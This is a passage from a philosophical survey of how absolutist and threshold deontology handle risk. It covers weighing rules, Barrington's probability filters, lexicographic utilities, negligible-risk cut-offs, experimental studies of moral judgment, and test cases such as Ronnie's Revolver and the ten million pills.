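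How agents should reason once they have passed the threshold also matters, and the encyclopedia lists this question as unsettled. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes Moore's view as one on which consequentialist principles override deontological ones at a certain number of lives. Taken literally, this implies that if terrorists threaten 1,000 people and demand the deaths of 900 other innocent people, agents should kill the 900, because 100 more people survive. Under a weighing rule that counts each killing as 1,000 lives, killing the 900 would have to save 900,000 lives. The literal reading therefore avoids being a weighing rule only by offering much less protection than one. A defender would do better to keep the extra weight on killing above the threshold, but the view would then give the same verdicts as a weighing rule when the killing is certain.

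### Whether it is still deontology

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, argues that threshold deontology is misnamed, because a deontology has to be overriding. Suppose the only way to stop terrorists from destroying a city is to punish an innocent person. Smilansky grants that punishing him might be the right decision, but denies that anyone could make it as a deontologist. On his view, someone who follows the prohibition below the threshold and goes by the consequences above it is a pluralist, who holds two kinds of moral concern and lets each sometimes override the other.

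Cook answers that the two concerns are far from equal. With Nagel's threshold of fifty, one killing counts as much as fifty deaths, and the prohibition guides nearly all of a person's ordinary decisions. Cook accepts that a low threshold would make the view pluralist, so he requires a high one for the view to count as deontology. He adds that killing remains wrong to some degree even when it is permissible, whereas letting people die is not wrong at all below the threshold.

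Johnson develops the idea that a prohibition keeps some force even when it gives way. She borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a constraint, which may be permissible, and violating it, which is not. She compares two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to an efficient charity. Janik kills a bystander to stop a bomb that would kill 10,001. We would admire Claudia for acting with excitement and pride, but we would worry about Janik if he felt the same. Johnson thinks he should feel "tragic remorse", Stephen de Wijze's term for the anguish of someone who has done something terrible but right. In her view, this emotion shows that the constraint still applied and that Janik did not treat the bystander as a mere resource.

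Johnson seems right about Janik, but her point does not affect which acts are permissible. She says that tragic remorse makes no difference to whether one should choose the act. Someone who follows a weighing rule could kill the same bystander for the same benefit and feel just as much remorse.

Her other argument does concern permissibility. She argues that respecting people's dignity includes acknowledging everyone whom a decision affects, and that the acknowledgment is insincere if no number of them could change the decision. An absolutist might answer that Janik can take the 10,001 seriously by trying every other way to save them. If Johnson is right, though, her argument also counts against a fixed probability threshold. Under such a rule, the number of people threatened by a bomb makes no difference once the risk of killing an innocent person reaches 5%.

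### How people judge

*Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments testing whether people reason in this way. Participants rated, from −5 to 5, how confident they were that someone should carry out a plan. In one experiment, the plan was the only way to save people from a terrorist attack, but it would kill bystanders. Most participants opposed killing 99 to save 100. They split about evenly on killing one to save two, and most supported killing one to save 100. Absolutists would reject all three plans, and people who only count lives would accept all three.

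Nelkin and colleagues take this as support for threshold deontology with a much lower threshold than philosophers assume. But the results fit a weighing rule at least as well. The average answers were nearly identical for killing one to save two, 10 to save 20, and 100 to save 200. Under a weighing rule, each additional killing requires the same number of additional rescues, so answers should depend on the ratio. If participants had required a catastrophe before killing, they should have been more willing to act when 200 lives were at stake than when two were.

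The results are also awkward for Cook, who wants to use popular judgment to locate the threshold and wants that threshold to be high. Participants split evenly on killing to save two lives, far fewer than Nagel's fifty. This does not show that each participant had a threshold of two, since some may have had much higher ones, but it gives little support to the idea that common sense permits killing only to prevent a catastrophe.

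Other experiments tested multiplication directly. Participants judged a rocket that would save five people about the same whether it was certain to kill one person or had a 1% chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, as the multiplying rule requires for equal judgements. Participants did not multiply in the same way for rescues. They generally favoured sacrificing four people to save five for certain, but opposed sacrificing four for a 1% chance of saving 500, which is closer to Nagel's demand for certainty.

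Multiplying the probability of death by the number of people at risk also failed to predict participants' judgments when the researchers changed the starting risk. To save two people, participants would raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25%, but not from 75% to 100%, though each increase adds one expected death. They had no significant preference between raising the risk from 0% to 95%, which adds 3.8 expected deaths, and raising it from 95% to 100%, which adds 0.2. People apparently object strongly to making a death certain, and no single weight can represent that. Nelkin and colleagues note that threshold deontologists have no worked-out principle to explain this either.

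Baron and Leshner studied people who say a value is absolute in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). In one experiment, 49 people recruited online played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Its possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. For each pairing of a benefit with a harm, participants judged 16 combinations of probabilities. They also said whether they would accept the wheat if the probability of harm was low enough, or only if there was no harm. Baron and Leshner counted the second answer, or rejecting the wheat even without harm, as a sign of a protected value. The table gives the share of cases in which participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

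| Probability of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

People who had said that only zero harm was acceptable still approved the wheat in over two-fifths of cases when the risk was smallest. Baron and Leshner describe such values as "strong opinions, weakly held". They also raise the more charitable possibility that these participants treated a risk of one in 10 million as no risk. If so, the benefit should hardly have mattered at that level of risk. But approval fell from 43.0% to 13.4% when the probability of the benefit dropped from 100% to 10%, so at least some participants seem to have been weighing the risk against the benefit.

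A further experiment with 52 people varied the amount of harm as well as its probability, across ten issues that included extinctions, racial discrimination and child labour. Among the 29 who treated some values as protected and others not, approval of risks to both kinds fell as the number of instances rose from 1 to 125. Participants with protected values accepted a one in 10 million chance of a single instance more than half the time, which shows that people who call a value absolute seldom mean that it forbids every risk. Their answers could still reflect a probability threshold, because the experiment did not test whether they would accept a substantial risk in return for ever larger benefits.

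### Lives, headaches and money

Threshold deontologists concede the most important premise of the collapse argument, that a large enough finite benefit can justify even an act that is certain to violate a prohibition. Those who also multiply the catastrophe threshold by the probability of a violation have a rule for weighing risks of killing against benefits, with the threshold as the weight. They can still deny that every kind of benefit counts towards meeting the threshold.

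Samantha Brennan, whose account Cook discusses, holds that no number of minor headaches could justify a murder, because a headache is too trivial to count towards the threshold. She also requires that at least one beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim. A prohibition of this kind can give way when 1,000 lives are at stake and remain absolute against headaches. In the example of the customer records, an agent that could break the law only to save lives would refuse to break it for a client's 50 million euros, whereas the weighing agent would break it.

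Cook objects that such restrictions have odd results. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless I remove one person's arm. Brennan's rule forbids this, since none of the million would lose as much as the person whose arm I would remove. If one more person's arm is also at risk, the rule is satisfied and the million thumbs count. Cook would rather let every benefit count a little, which brings him closer to a weighing rule.

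Money creates another problem, because it can buy things that do count towards the threshold. If the client offers to give the 50 million euros to a hospital, the agent has to decide whether the patients' lives count. If they do, enough money can justify breaking the prohibition after all. Johnson allows a similar indirect effect when she says that the loss of a tree species cannot itself help to justify harming a person, but that the resulting harm to people can.

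## A fixed cut-off that no benefit can move

Absolutists who think nothing can justify a violation can use a fixed probability threshold, t, as a filter. The agent first discards every option whose probability of violation is t or higher, whatever its benefits, and then chooses among the rest.

Suppose the agent with the customer records has a threshold of 5% and three options. It can copy the records to a server abroad, which is worth 10 million euros and has a 6% chance of being illegal. It can use a domestic server, which is worth 2 million and has a 1% chance of being illegal. Or it can do nothing. The filter discards the foreign server because 6% is above the threshold. The agent then prices the 1% risk at 1% × 50 million = 0.5 million euros and chooses the domestic server, which is worth a net 1.5 million, over doing nothing. It would make the same choice if the foreign server were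 worth 10 billion, because it drops that option before comparing any benefits.

This procedure suits Nozick's view of rights as side constraints, because benefits play no part in deciding which options are open to the agent.

### Barrington's filter

The most detailed version is "Filtered Maximization", a chapter of Barrington's thesis. It begins with five requirements for an absolutist theory of risk. Benefits must never justify a large risk of violating a duty, but they may justify a small risk. The theory must be sensitive to how serious a possible violation is and to how likely it is. Higher-ranked duties must take precedence over lower-ranked ones. The ceiling model meets the first four requirements but fails the last, because it implies that Gary, the charity president, should keep a dollar instead of saving one more life.

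In Barrington's model, each kind of violation has a penalty, such as 10 million for killing someone and 10,000 for breaking a promise. The filter discards any act whose expected penalty exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1,000, Gary may run a risk of up to one in 10,000 of killing one person, one in 20,000 of killing two, or one in 10 of breaking a promise. The table applies this limit to his cars, with an invented risk for the dangerous one.

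| Option | Risk | Expected penalty | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous car | 1 in 1,000 of killing one person | 10,000 | No |
| Well-maintained car | 1 in 1 million of killing one person | 10 | Yes |
| Car that would launch nuclear weapons in a crash | 1 in 1 million of killing 8 billion people | 80 billion | No |
| Self-driving car | 1 in 10 billion of killing one person | 0.001 | Yes |

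Gary then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value. Possible killings also lower an option's expected value, so he prefers the self-driving car to the well-maintained one, even though the cut-off rules out neither.

Barrington applies several filters in turn to rank one duty above another. The first might count only killings, the second might count killings and lives saved, and the final comparison might count everything of value. The model doesn't need to cap the value of saving lives. An extra life is still worth 1 million units when Gary is already saving 5 million people, so he pays the dollar.

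Duties of equal rank can be weighed against each other inside a filter. Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Barrington suggests a penalty of 100 for lying and 100,000 for helping the murderer. One might then lie to prevent even a one-in-1,000 chance of the friend's murder, but never for an ordinary benefit. All the model's weights are finite, so it is absolutist only because ordinary benefits do not count in the filters.

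Barrington leaves open what an agent should do if the filter discards every option. Suppose a driver whose brakes have failed must turn into one of two streets, with a 6% chance of killing someone in the first and a 60% chance in the second. A 5% filter discards both, although the first is better. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that a theory has this problem if it prohibits acts solely because of their own risk, permits some risks, and forbids some acts that are not certain violations.

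The simpler model in *Absolutist AI* avoids it by comparing options. The agent calculates each option's expected violation, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and takes the option with the lowest result. Unrounded expected value breaks ties. If one killing counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, any risk below 5% rounds to 0, and a benefit can justify it. A 6% risk rounds to 0.1, and no benefit can justify it while some other option rounds to 0. The driver compares 0.1 with 0.6 and takes the first street.

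If the two risks were 6% and 14%, both would round to 0.1 and the agent would choose by expected value. Barrington counts this as an advantage over always taking the smallest risk, which would mean giving up a cure for billions of headaches to avoid a tiny extra chance of killing someone. But risks of 96% and 100% also round to the same number. If those were the only options, a large enough benefit could justify a certain killing, so the rounding rule is absolute only when the agent has an option whose risk rounds to a lower number.

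### Ronnie's Revolver

Barrington uses this case to show that an agent with such a rule is not maximising expected value. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one chamber is loaded but not which. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he does not pull it. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten Amber, and nobody else is in danger. The table uses illustrative values of −1,000 for killing Amber, −1 for frightening her and −100,000 for the other deaths.

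| | Chamber 1 loaded (1%) | Another chamber loaded (99%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | −1,000 | −1 | −10.99 |
| Do not pull | −100,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

With a cut-off of 5%, the 1% risk of killing Amber counts as zero. Ronnie's choice then depends only on expected value, so he should pull the trigger. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber, and no number of lives could justify that. If he knew that another chamber was loaded, he would be frightening her for nothing. So Ronnie should pull the trigger when he doesn't know which chamber is loaded, even though it would be wrong to pull it if he knew, whichever chamber it was.

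This violates the sure-thing principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you ought to choose an option if you ought to choose it supposing that some event you cannot influence occurs, and also ought to choose it supposing that the event does not occur.

No expected-value rule can give all three of Ronnie's verdicts. To match his verdicts when he knows which chamber is loaded, the rule must assign a lower value to killing Amber than to letting the others die, and to frightening her than to doing nothing. Pulling the trigger then has the worse outcome whichever chamber is loaded, so its expected value is lower whatever the probabilities.

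The ceiling model cannot match these verdicts either. When the benefit is certain, a critic could imitate a fixed threshold by putting a ceiling on benefits. But in Ronnie's case the benefit and the killing both depend on chamber 1, so the 1% probability reduces them equally. Under the ceiling model, saving any number of lives counts for less than one killing, so the model never supports pulling the trigger.

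It is less clear whether the violation is a defect. Barrington admits that it seems absurd, as if Ronnie knew that God would tell him not to pull the trigger, whichever chamber was loaded, and ought to pull it anyway. Barrington replies that the two verdicts have different reasons. The prohibition would forbid Ronnie to pull the trigger if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, and he would have no reason to pull it if he knew that another chamber was. While he is uncertain, the risk is too small for the prohibition to apply, and the possible deaths give him a reason to act.

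Barrington also changes the case so that the other people are in danger only if chamber 67 is loaded. Pulling the trigger now has a 1% chance of killing Amber and a separate 1% chance of saving the others. An absolutist who permits small risks should presumably permit this one. Since each option's possible outcomes have the same probabilities as before, Barrington finds it hard to see why the verdict should change.

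There may be a reason to treat the two cases differently. In the original case, pulling the trigger can do good only if it kills Amber, whereas in the new case it does good only if it doesn't kill her. An absolutist who would never kill one person to save many could reject a gamble that does good only through such a killing. But this objection concerns how the benefit comes about, so someone whose only test is the probability of a violation cannot make it.

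### Why 5% and not 4%?

Critics also ask where the cut-off comes from. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how going to a game could be entirely innocent if it has a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbidden at 28%. Part of the answer is Lee-Stronach's proof that absolutists must have a cut-off if they judge each act by its own risk and permit some risks but forbid others that fall short of certainty. The proof does not explain why the cut-off should be at one number and not another.

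Tarsney derives a number from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket pays less than the first if the coin lands heads. But the two are equally likely to pay at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first. Choosing a dominated option seems irrational, because anything that could be said for it could also be said for the option that dominates it.

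Suppose I have a ticket for a game but may have promised to help my friend Petunia paint her house. Leaving the promise aside, going to the game is worth 20 to me and painting is worth 5. Tarsney assigns infinite positive value to keeping a promise and infinite negative value to breaking one, which means only that keeping a promise ranks above every ordinary outcome and breaking one ranks below. The table shows how likely each option is to reach each level of value.

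| Probability that I promised | Option | At least 5 | At least 20 | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Paint | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | Go to the game | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 49% | Paint | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | Go to the game | 51% | 51% | 0% |

At 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so it dominates. At 49%, the game is slightly more likely to be worth at least 20, so neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%, and it would still be 50% if the game were worth 20 million, because dominance depends on the order of the outcomes and not on the distances between them. This gives the absolutist an argument for a fixed threshold.

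The argument assumes, among other things, that I know what the game and the painting are worth to me. If my team has a one in three chance of losing, and watching it lose would be worth −10, the game is less likely to be worth 20 and the threshold falls to 40%.

A less obvious assumption is that keeping the promise is better than any ordinary benefit. If keeping it had no special value, painting would be worth 5 for certain. Painting could then dominate only if I was certain that I had promised, because otherwise the game would have some chance of being worth 20. The assumption is plausible for promises but less so for killing. People constantly refrain from killing each other, and it would be odd to rank each instance above every ordinary good.

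Tarsney points out that the argument also works with large finite values, such as 9,001 for keeping a promise and −9,001 for breaking one. But then it works only for limited benefits. If the game were worth 10,000, it would offer a 50% chance of something better than keeping the promise, and painting would no longer dominate. So the threshold stays fixed whatever the benefit only because Tarsney's absolutist already ranks promises above all ordinary benefits, and the argument gives no independent reason for that ranking.

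The cut-off is also too high for serious wrongs, since a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. Tarsney replies that avoiding dominated options may be only a minimum requirement, and that absolutists can argue for stricter thresholds on other grounds. He also notes that general uncertainty about how valuable one's options are can lower the threshold, even close to zero. But the threshold then rises with how much good one gives up by obeying the prohibition, so it depends on the stakes.

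Barrington says only that context determines how coarsely the agent rounds, so absolutists who want a cut-off of 5% still have to choose it themselves. If the context includes the size of the benefit, this threshold will also vary with the stakes.

### Very small changes in risk

A fixed cut-off can also give enormous importance to a tiny change in probability. Suppose a billion-euro transfer has a 5.01% chance of being illegal, and changing the contract would reduce this to 4.99%. Without the change, the agent must refuse the transfer, so by its own valuation it should be willing to pay more than 990 million euros to make the change. But it should pay only 10,000 euros to reduce the risk by the same amount again, to 4.97%.

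Defenders can reply that absolutism requires a point at which benefits stop counting. Barrington gives this reply for cases in which even a tiny additional risk moves an option to a higher rounded number. If a benefit could always justify some more risk, the agent would be maximising expected value.

Barrington also thinks the filter satisfies continuity, but this seems wrong, because the benefit needed to justify a risk still jumps to infinity at the cut-off.

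But a fixed limit does not require this jump. The agent could multiply the probability by 50 million euros as before, then divide by 1 − p/5%. A 4% risk would cost 10 million euros instead of 2 million, and a 4.9% risk would cost 122.5 million. The price would rise without limit as the risk approached 5%, instead of jumping from 2.5 million to infinity, and still no benefit could justify a 5% risk. The agent would turn down more tasks with risks of 3% or 4%, but that may be acceptable in exchange for a less arbitrary boundary.

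### Splitting an act

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers on separate paths, each about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier. You may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who is unaware of the danger, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. If the threshold is 5%, you may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so you may not shoot both, and it seems absurd that it should matter whether you use one bullet or two. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the threshold can apply to each person separately if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly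 killed, so you may shoot both. Huemer objects that this rule gives the wrong result in another case. Suppose the highest permissible risk to any one person is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed, so the rule forbids the shot and permits the destruction of a city.

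Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) also replies to Jackson and Smith. As Huemer roughly describes the reply, the threshold applies to sequences of acts as well as to single acts, so shooting one skier can make it wrong to shoot the other. Barrington suggests something similar for an agent that replaces one certain killing with 100 acts that each have a 1% chance of killing. After the first act, the agent should round more finely, which lowers the risk it is allowed to take from then on. Both proposals close the loophole by making an agent's duties depend on what it has already done. Huemer objects that a juror who had already helped to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence might then need stronger evidence to convict than the rest of the next jury.

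Splitting an act does not always reduce the risk of each part. Suppose the agent divides the customer records into ten batches, and the legality of every batch depends on the same disputed clause. If the whole transfer has a 20% chance of being illegal, so does each batch. Describing the possible violations more finely does not help either, because Barrington's filter adds up all the ways in which an act might violate a duty. Finer descriptions help only against rules that ignore improbable outcomes one by one.

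Randomising, as in the earlier example of the ten-sided die, is harder to block. If 99 of the revolver's 100 chambers are loaded and Ronnie will pull the trigger only if five coins all land heads, the plan has a 3.1% chance of killing Amber and passes the filter. Barrington finds it hard to justify permitting this. Ronnie could apply the filter again after the coins landed heads, when the risk of pulling the trigger would be 99%, but that would not help if a machine tossed the coins and fired the gun.

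### Avoiding information

A fixed cut-off can also reward an agent for not investigating. Suppose a transfer has a 4% chance of being illegal, and a lawyer could tell the agent for free whether it is. For risks below 5%, the agent treats a violation as a loss of 50 million euros, weighted by its probability, but it refuses any transfer it knows to be illegal.

| Value of the task | Expected value without asking | Expected value after asking |
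|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million euros | 0.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 100 million euros | 98 million | 96 million |

For the smaller task, asking the lawyer is worthwhile because it removes the risk of breaking the law. For the larger task, the agent does better by its own valuation if it doesn't ask, because it would rather run a 4% risk of a violation than a 4% risk of having to give up 100 million euros. It has this incentive not to ask whenever the task is worth more than the 50 million euro weight. A weighing agent has no such incentive, because it would carry out the larger task even if the lawyer said it was illegal. Ronnie is in the same position as the agent with the cut-off. If he could open the revolver and look, he would not pull the trigger whatever he found, so by the values in the table he does better not to look.

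Applying the threshold to each person separately makes the problem worse. In a case adapted from Tarsney, pressing a button will kill 1,000 suspected attackers and save 10,000 people. Exactly ten suspects are innocent, but the agent doesn't know which, so each has a 1% chance of being innocent. A per-person threshold of 5% therefore permits pressing the button. If the agent reads a list of the ten names, the same threshold forbids it. Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that people may kill innocents to save many others only as long as they avoid learning who the victims are. A threshold for the whole act avoids this result, because the agent knows from the start that pressing the button will kill innocent people.

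The obvious remedy is to require the agent to investigate before applying the filter. Anscombe's warning about unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities suggests that an absolutist would want this anyway. The agent would have to ask the lawyer, and Ronnie would have to open the revolver if he could. But investigation takes time and money, so the agent also needs a rule for when to stop. If the rule lets it stop sooner when the benefit of acting is larger, a large enough benefit can keep it from learning that an act is forbidden. To prevent this, the absolutist must set both the cut-off and the required amount of investigation without regard to the benefit.

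## Ranking the prohibition first and ignoring negligible risks

A filter discards some options before the agent compares benefits. An absolutist could instead keep every option and rank them by the risk of a violation, using benefits only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic rule. It needs no cut-off, so nobody has to justify drawing the line at 5% rather than 4%. But on its own it rules out most of ordinary life, so its defenders have had to add a cut-off for risks too small to consider.

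### Infinite penalties

An infinite penalty for killing gives every risk of death the same score, although it looks like a simpler way to put the prohibition first. In Martin Smith's case of the doctor with three medicines, the safest medicine scores minus infinity, and so does leaving the disease untreated, which is certain to kill the patient.

Smith, following Lee-Stronach, points out that expected utility theory permits any option that no other option beats. The doctor's four options tie, so the theory makes all of them permissible, not all of them wrong as one might think. Barrington notes that if every available act carries some risk of violating a duty, an infinite penalty permits even the acts that are certain to violate it. An infinite penalty also fails to distinguish one death from two, because twice infinity is still infinity.

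### Two-part utilities

Lexicographic utilities avoid these ties by using two scores. In Smith's version, the first score records deaths and the second records headaches, so a death has a utility of (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The agent calculates an expected value for each score separately, then compares options on the first score and uses the second only to break a tie.

| Option | With an infinite penalty | With two-part utilities |
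|---|---|---|
| First medicine (20% risk of death) | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medicine (1%) | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medicine (1 in 100 million) | −∞ | (−1/100,000,000, 0) |
| No medicine (certain death) | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

The doctor must now prescribe the third medicine. Two deaths score (−2, 0), which is worse than one death. A million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which is better than one death.

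Nothing in this calculation is infinite. On Smith's interpretation, headaches matter morally only once the agent has taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. Lee-Stronach offers a similar rationale in *Morality, Uncertainty*, where the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong in the process. If someone tortures a child to make a whole society happy, the happiness has little or no moral value to set against the torture. Lee-Stronach finds a precedent in Kant, who thought that a good will was the condition of every other good.

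The two-part model gives up the continuity axiom. In its usual form, the axiom concerns three outcomes, ordered from best to worst. It requires some probability p at which the second outcome is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the first with probability p and the third otherwise. Suppose the outcomes are being free of pain, having a headache and dying. If p is 1, the gamble certainly leaves the person free of pain, which is better than a headache. If p is any lower, the gamble carries some risk of death, so the two-part model ranks it below the headache. No value of p makes the gamble and the headache equally good.

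An agent can drop continuity and keep the other two main axioms of orthodox expected utility theory, order and independence. Order requires a consistent ranking of all options. Independence requires that if one option is better than another, a given chance of the first is better than the same chance of the second, other things being equal. Lexicographic utilities can represent the preferences of any agent who satisfies both axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern foundations, mentioned the possibility of lexicographic utilities in 1947, and Smith credits Melvin Hausner's "Multidimensional Utilities" (1954) with developing it in detail.

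### A drive to the pharmacy

The two-part model handles the doctor's case well because all of the doctor's options are dangerous, but it does much worse when one option is nearly safe. Smith imagines driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. If the drive has a one in 10 million chance of killing someone, its expected utility is (−1/10,000,000, 0), while that of staying at home is (0, −1). Because the first number takes priority, the model requires staying at home, even if the same drive could also cure a billion other people's headaches.

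The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach "implausibly fanatical". Lee-Stronach acknowledges that under such a rule, even the slightest chance of doing what is right takes priority over any amount of good, even if that good is certain.

Lee-Stronach nevertheless proves that a lexicographic rule can meet a set of conditions widely accepted in the debate over absolutism and risk. One condition is that some acts are permissible even though they might violate a prohibition. The lexicographic rule meets it by letting the doctor prescribe the least dangerous medicine. But this condition is weaker than it sounds, because a rule can meet it and still forbid driving to the airport when the driver could safely stay at home, as the lexicographic rule does. Critics want an absolutist to permit that drive.

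Exact ties between risks are also rare, so if the benefits of an act matter only when two options are equally likely to kill someone, they will almost never matter. Barrington quotes Shelly Kagan's description of people who must "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move" for fear of killing someone.

### Leaving out negligible risks

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) keeps the lexicographic ranking but adds a cut-off for negligible risks. The agent leaves out any outcome whose probability falls below the cut-off, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, and then ranks the options. With a cut-off of one in 5 million, the agent ignores the fatal accident when deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy. The drive now scores (0, 0), which beats (0, −1). If the chance of an accident were one in 4 million, the agent would have to count it, and no number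 of headaches could justify the drive.

Martin Smith adopts the same idea but keeps the improbable outcomes in the agent's model and has the agent ignore them when deciding. This matters when the agent learns something new. Suppose a patient has a 99% chance of having a cold, a 0.99% chance of having flu and a 0.01% chance of having a rare disease that would make the usual medicine fatal. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the doctor may ignore the rare disease. A test then rules out a cold, which raises the probability of the rare disease to 1%. Under Smith's rule, the doctor must now take it into account. A doctor who had deleted the disease from the model would conclude that the patient certainly had flu.

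Smith's rule permits people to ignore negligible risks but does not require it. Smith also rejects the common view that ignoring these risks is useful only to people who are short of time. On the lexicographic picture, anyone who treats a short drive as a matter of life and death can no longer see any value in relieving a headache, even with unlimited time to think.

Barrington traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities to a 1714 letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli discussed the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, which is therefore infinite, although half of all games pay only $2. Someone who ignores outcomes less likely than one in 1,000 stops counting after nine tosses and values the game at about $9. Specialists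 in public health and risk assessment also ignore sufficiently small risks, which they call *de minimis*.

Kantians have a particular reason to want such a device. Kant held that things have a price, because something of equal value can replace them, whereas people have a dignity above all price. In *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), Bjorndahl, London and Zollman ask how anyone can respect this distinction when a decision offers a material benefit at some risk to human dignity. Their notion of "morally insignificant risk" is meant to let a Kantian accept some of these benefits without giving up the distinction.

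The axioms explain why a Kantian needs something like a probability cut-off. A Kantian who keeps order and independence can score dignity and material goods separately or together. If the scores are separate and dignity comes first, no material benefit can justify any risk to a person. If there is a single score, a large enough material benefit will justify a certain death, unless the value of material goods has a ceiling. A cut-off avoids both results but violates independence as well as continuity. A headache is better than a death, so by independence a one in 10 million chance of a headache should be better than a one in 10 million chance of a death. An agent that ignores all outcomes with a probability below one in 5 million treats the two chances as equally good.

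### Ten million pills

A more serious difficulty is that the size of a risk depends on how one describes it. In another of Smith's cases, you can give your friend, who has a headache, a pill from a pile of 10 million. One pill is poisoned, the rest are painkillers, and you cannot tell them apart. With the cut-off at one in 5 million, you may ignore the risk and hand one over. If ten of the pills are poisoned, the chance of killing your friend is one in a million, five times the cut-off, so it seems that you should refuse. But the rule applies to outcomes, and there are several ways to list them.

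| How the agent lists the outcomes | Probability of each fatal outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All ten poisoned pills count as one outcome | 1 in 1 million | Do not hand over a pill |
| Each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, and the painkillers are one outcome | 1 in 10 million | You may hand over a pill |
| Every pill is a separate outcome | 1 in 10 million | None, because the agent ignores every outcome |

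Grouping equally bad outcomes together gives the right verdict here. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on up to ten. Because these outcomes are not equally bad, the agent must list them separately and may then ignore them all. The agent could therefore hand over a pill when up to ten people might die, but not when only one might.

Listing the outcomes as finely as possible gives 10 million separate outcomes, each with a probability of one in 10 million. All of them fall below the cut-off, including the harmless ones, so nothing is left from which to calculate an expected value. This happens even though a finer list seems more principled, since it contains more information. Smith shows that if we can keep dividing possibilities into less probable ones, we can describe the outcomes of any act so finely that they all fall below any given cut-off.

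Lee-Stronach anticipated this and proposed treating an outcome as negligible only if it is much less likely than the most likely outcome of the same act. The most likely outcome always remains, so the calculation always gives an answer. But the answer still depends on how the outcomes are described. Suppose again that only one pill is poisoned. If the agent treats all the painkillers as a single outcome, the poisoned pill is about 10 million times less likely, and the agent ignores it. If the agent lists every pill separately, the poisoned pill is as likely as any other, and the agent has to count it.

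Smith also proves that one can keep any possible outcome whole and divide the others until each is negligible by comparison. For example, the agent could count handing over each painkiller at each exact moment as a separate outcome, while counting the poisoned pill as a single outcome. With enough moments, every harmless outcome would be negligible by comparison, and the agent would treat handing over a pill as certain to kill. The rule allows this description of the choice, although nobody would use it.

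### Boris and Doris

A defender might hope that common sense will pick out a suitable description in each case. Barrington tests this with an example. Boris and Doris are military commanders with absolute duties not to kill civilians, and each wants to test a new missile. The cut-off for ignoring a risk is 0.3%, and each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. Boris's would hit a building containing 100 people, while Doris's would be equally likely to hit a building containing 99 people or one containing 101.

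Boris cannot ignore a 0.4% risk, so he must not test his missile. Doris faces two possible disasters, each with a probability of 0.2%, so she may ignore both and fire. Barrington points out that this is worse than an ordinary problem about descriptions, because each commander's list of outcomes suits the situation. Doris could ignore a risk of any size if it were divided among enough outcomes. If her missile had a 90% chance of malfunctioning and hitting one of 400 buildings, each equally likely and with a different number of occupants, the probability for each building would be 0.225%, so she could still ignore them all.

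Barrington has three further objections. The first two, familiar from Gary's choice between cars, are that an agent that ignores small risks does not care how small they are or how many people might die. The third is that such an agent makes strange choices about anything else that depends on the outcomes it ignores. Suppose someone offers the driver a ticket that pays a billion euros if the drive to the pharmacy ends in a fatal accident. At a probability of one in 10 million, the ticket is worth 100 euros on average, but a driver who treats the accident as impossible would not pay a cent for it and would sell such a ticket for a cent.

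One could use different cut-offs for different acts, so that the driver ignores the possibility of an accident when deciding whether to drive but not when deciding whether to buy the ticket. Barrington argues that this reply fails for some acts. For example, accepting a driving job that comes with accident insurance combines the two decisions, so it seems to require the driver both to ignore the possibility of an accident and to consider it.

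### A tolerance for small differences

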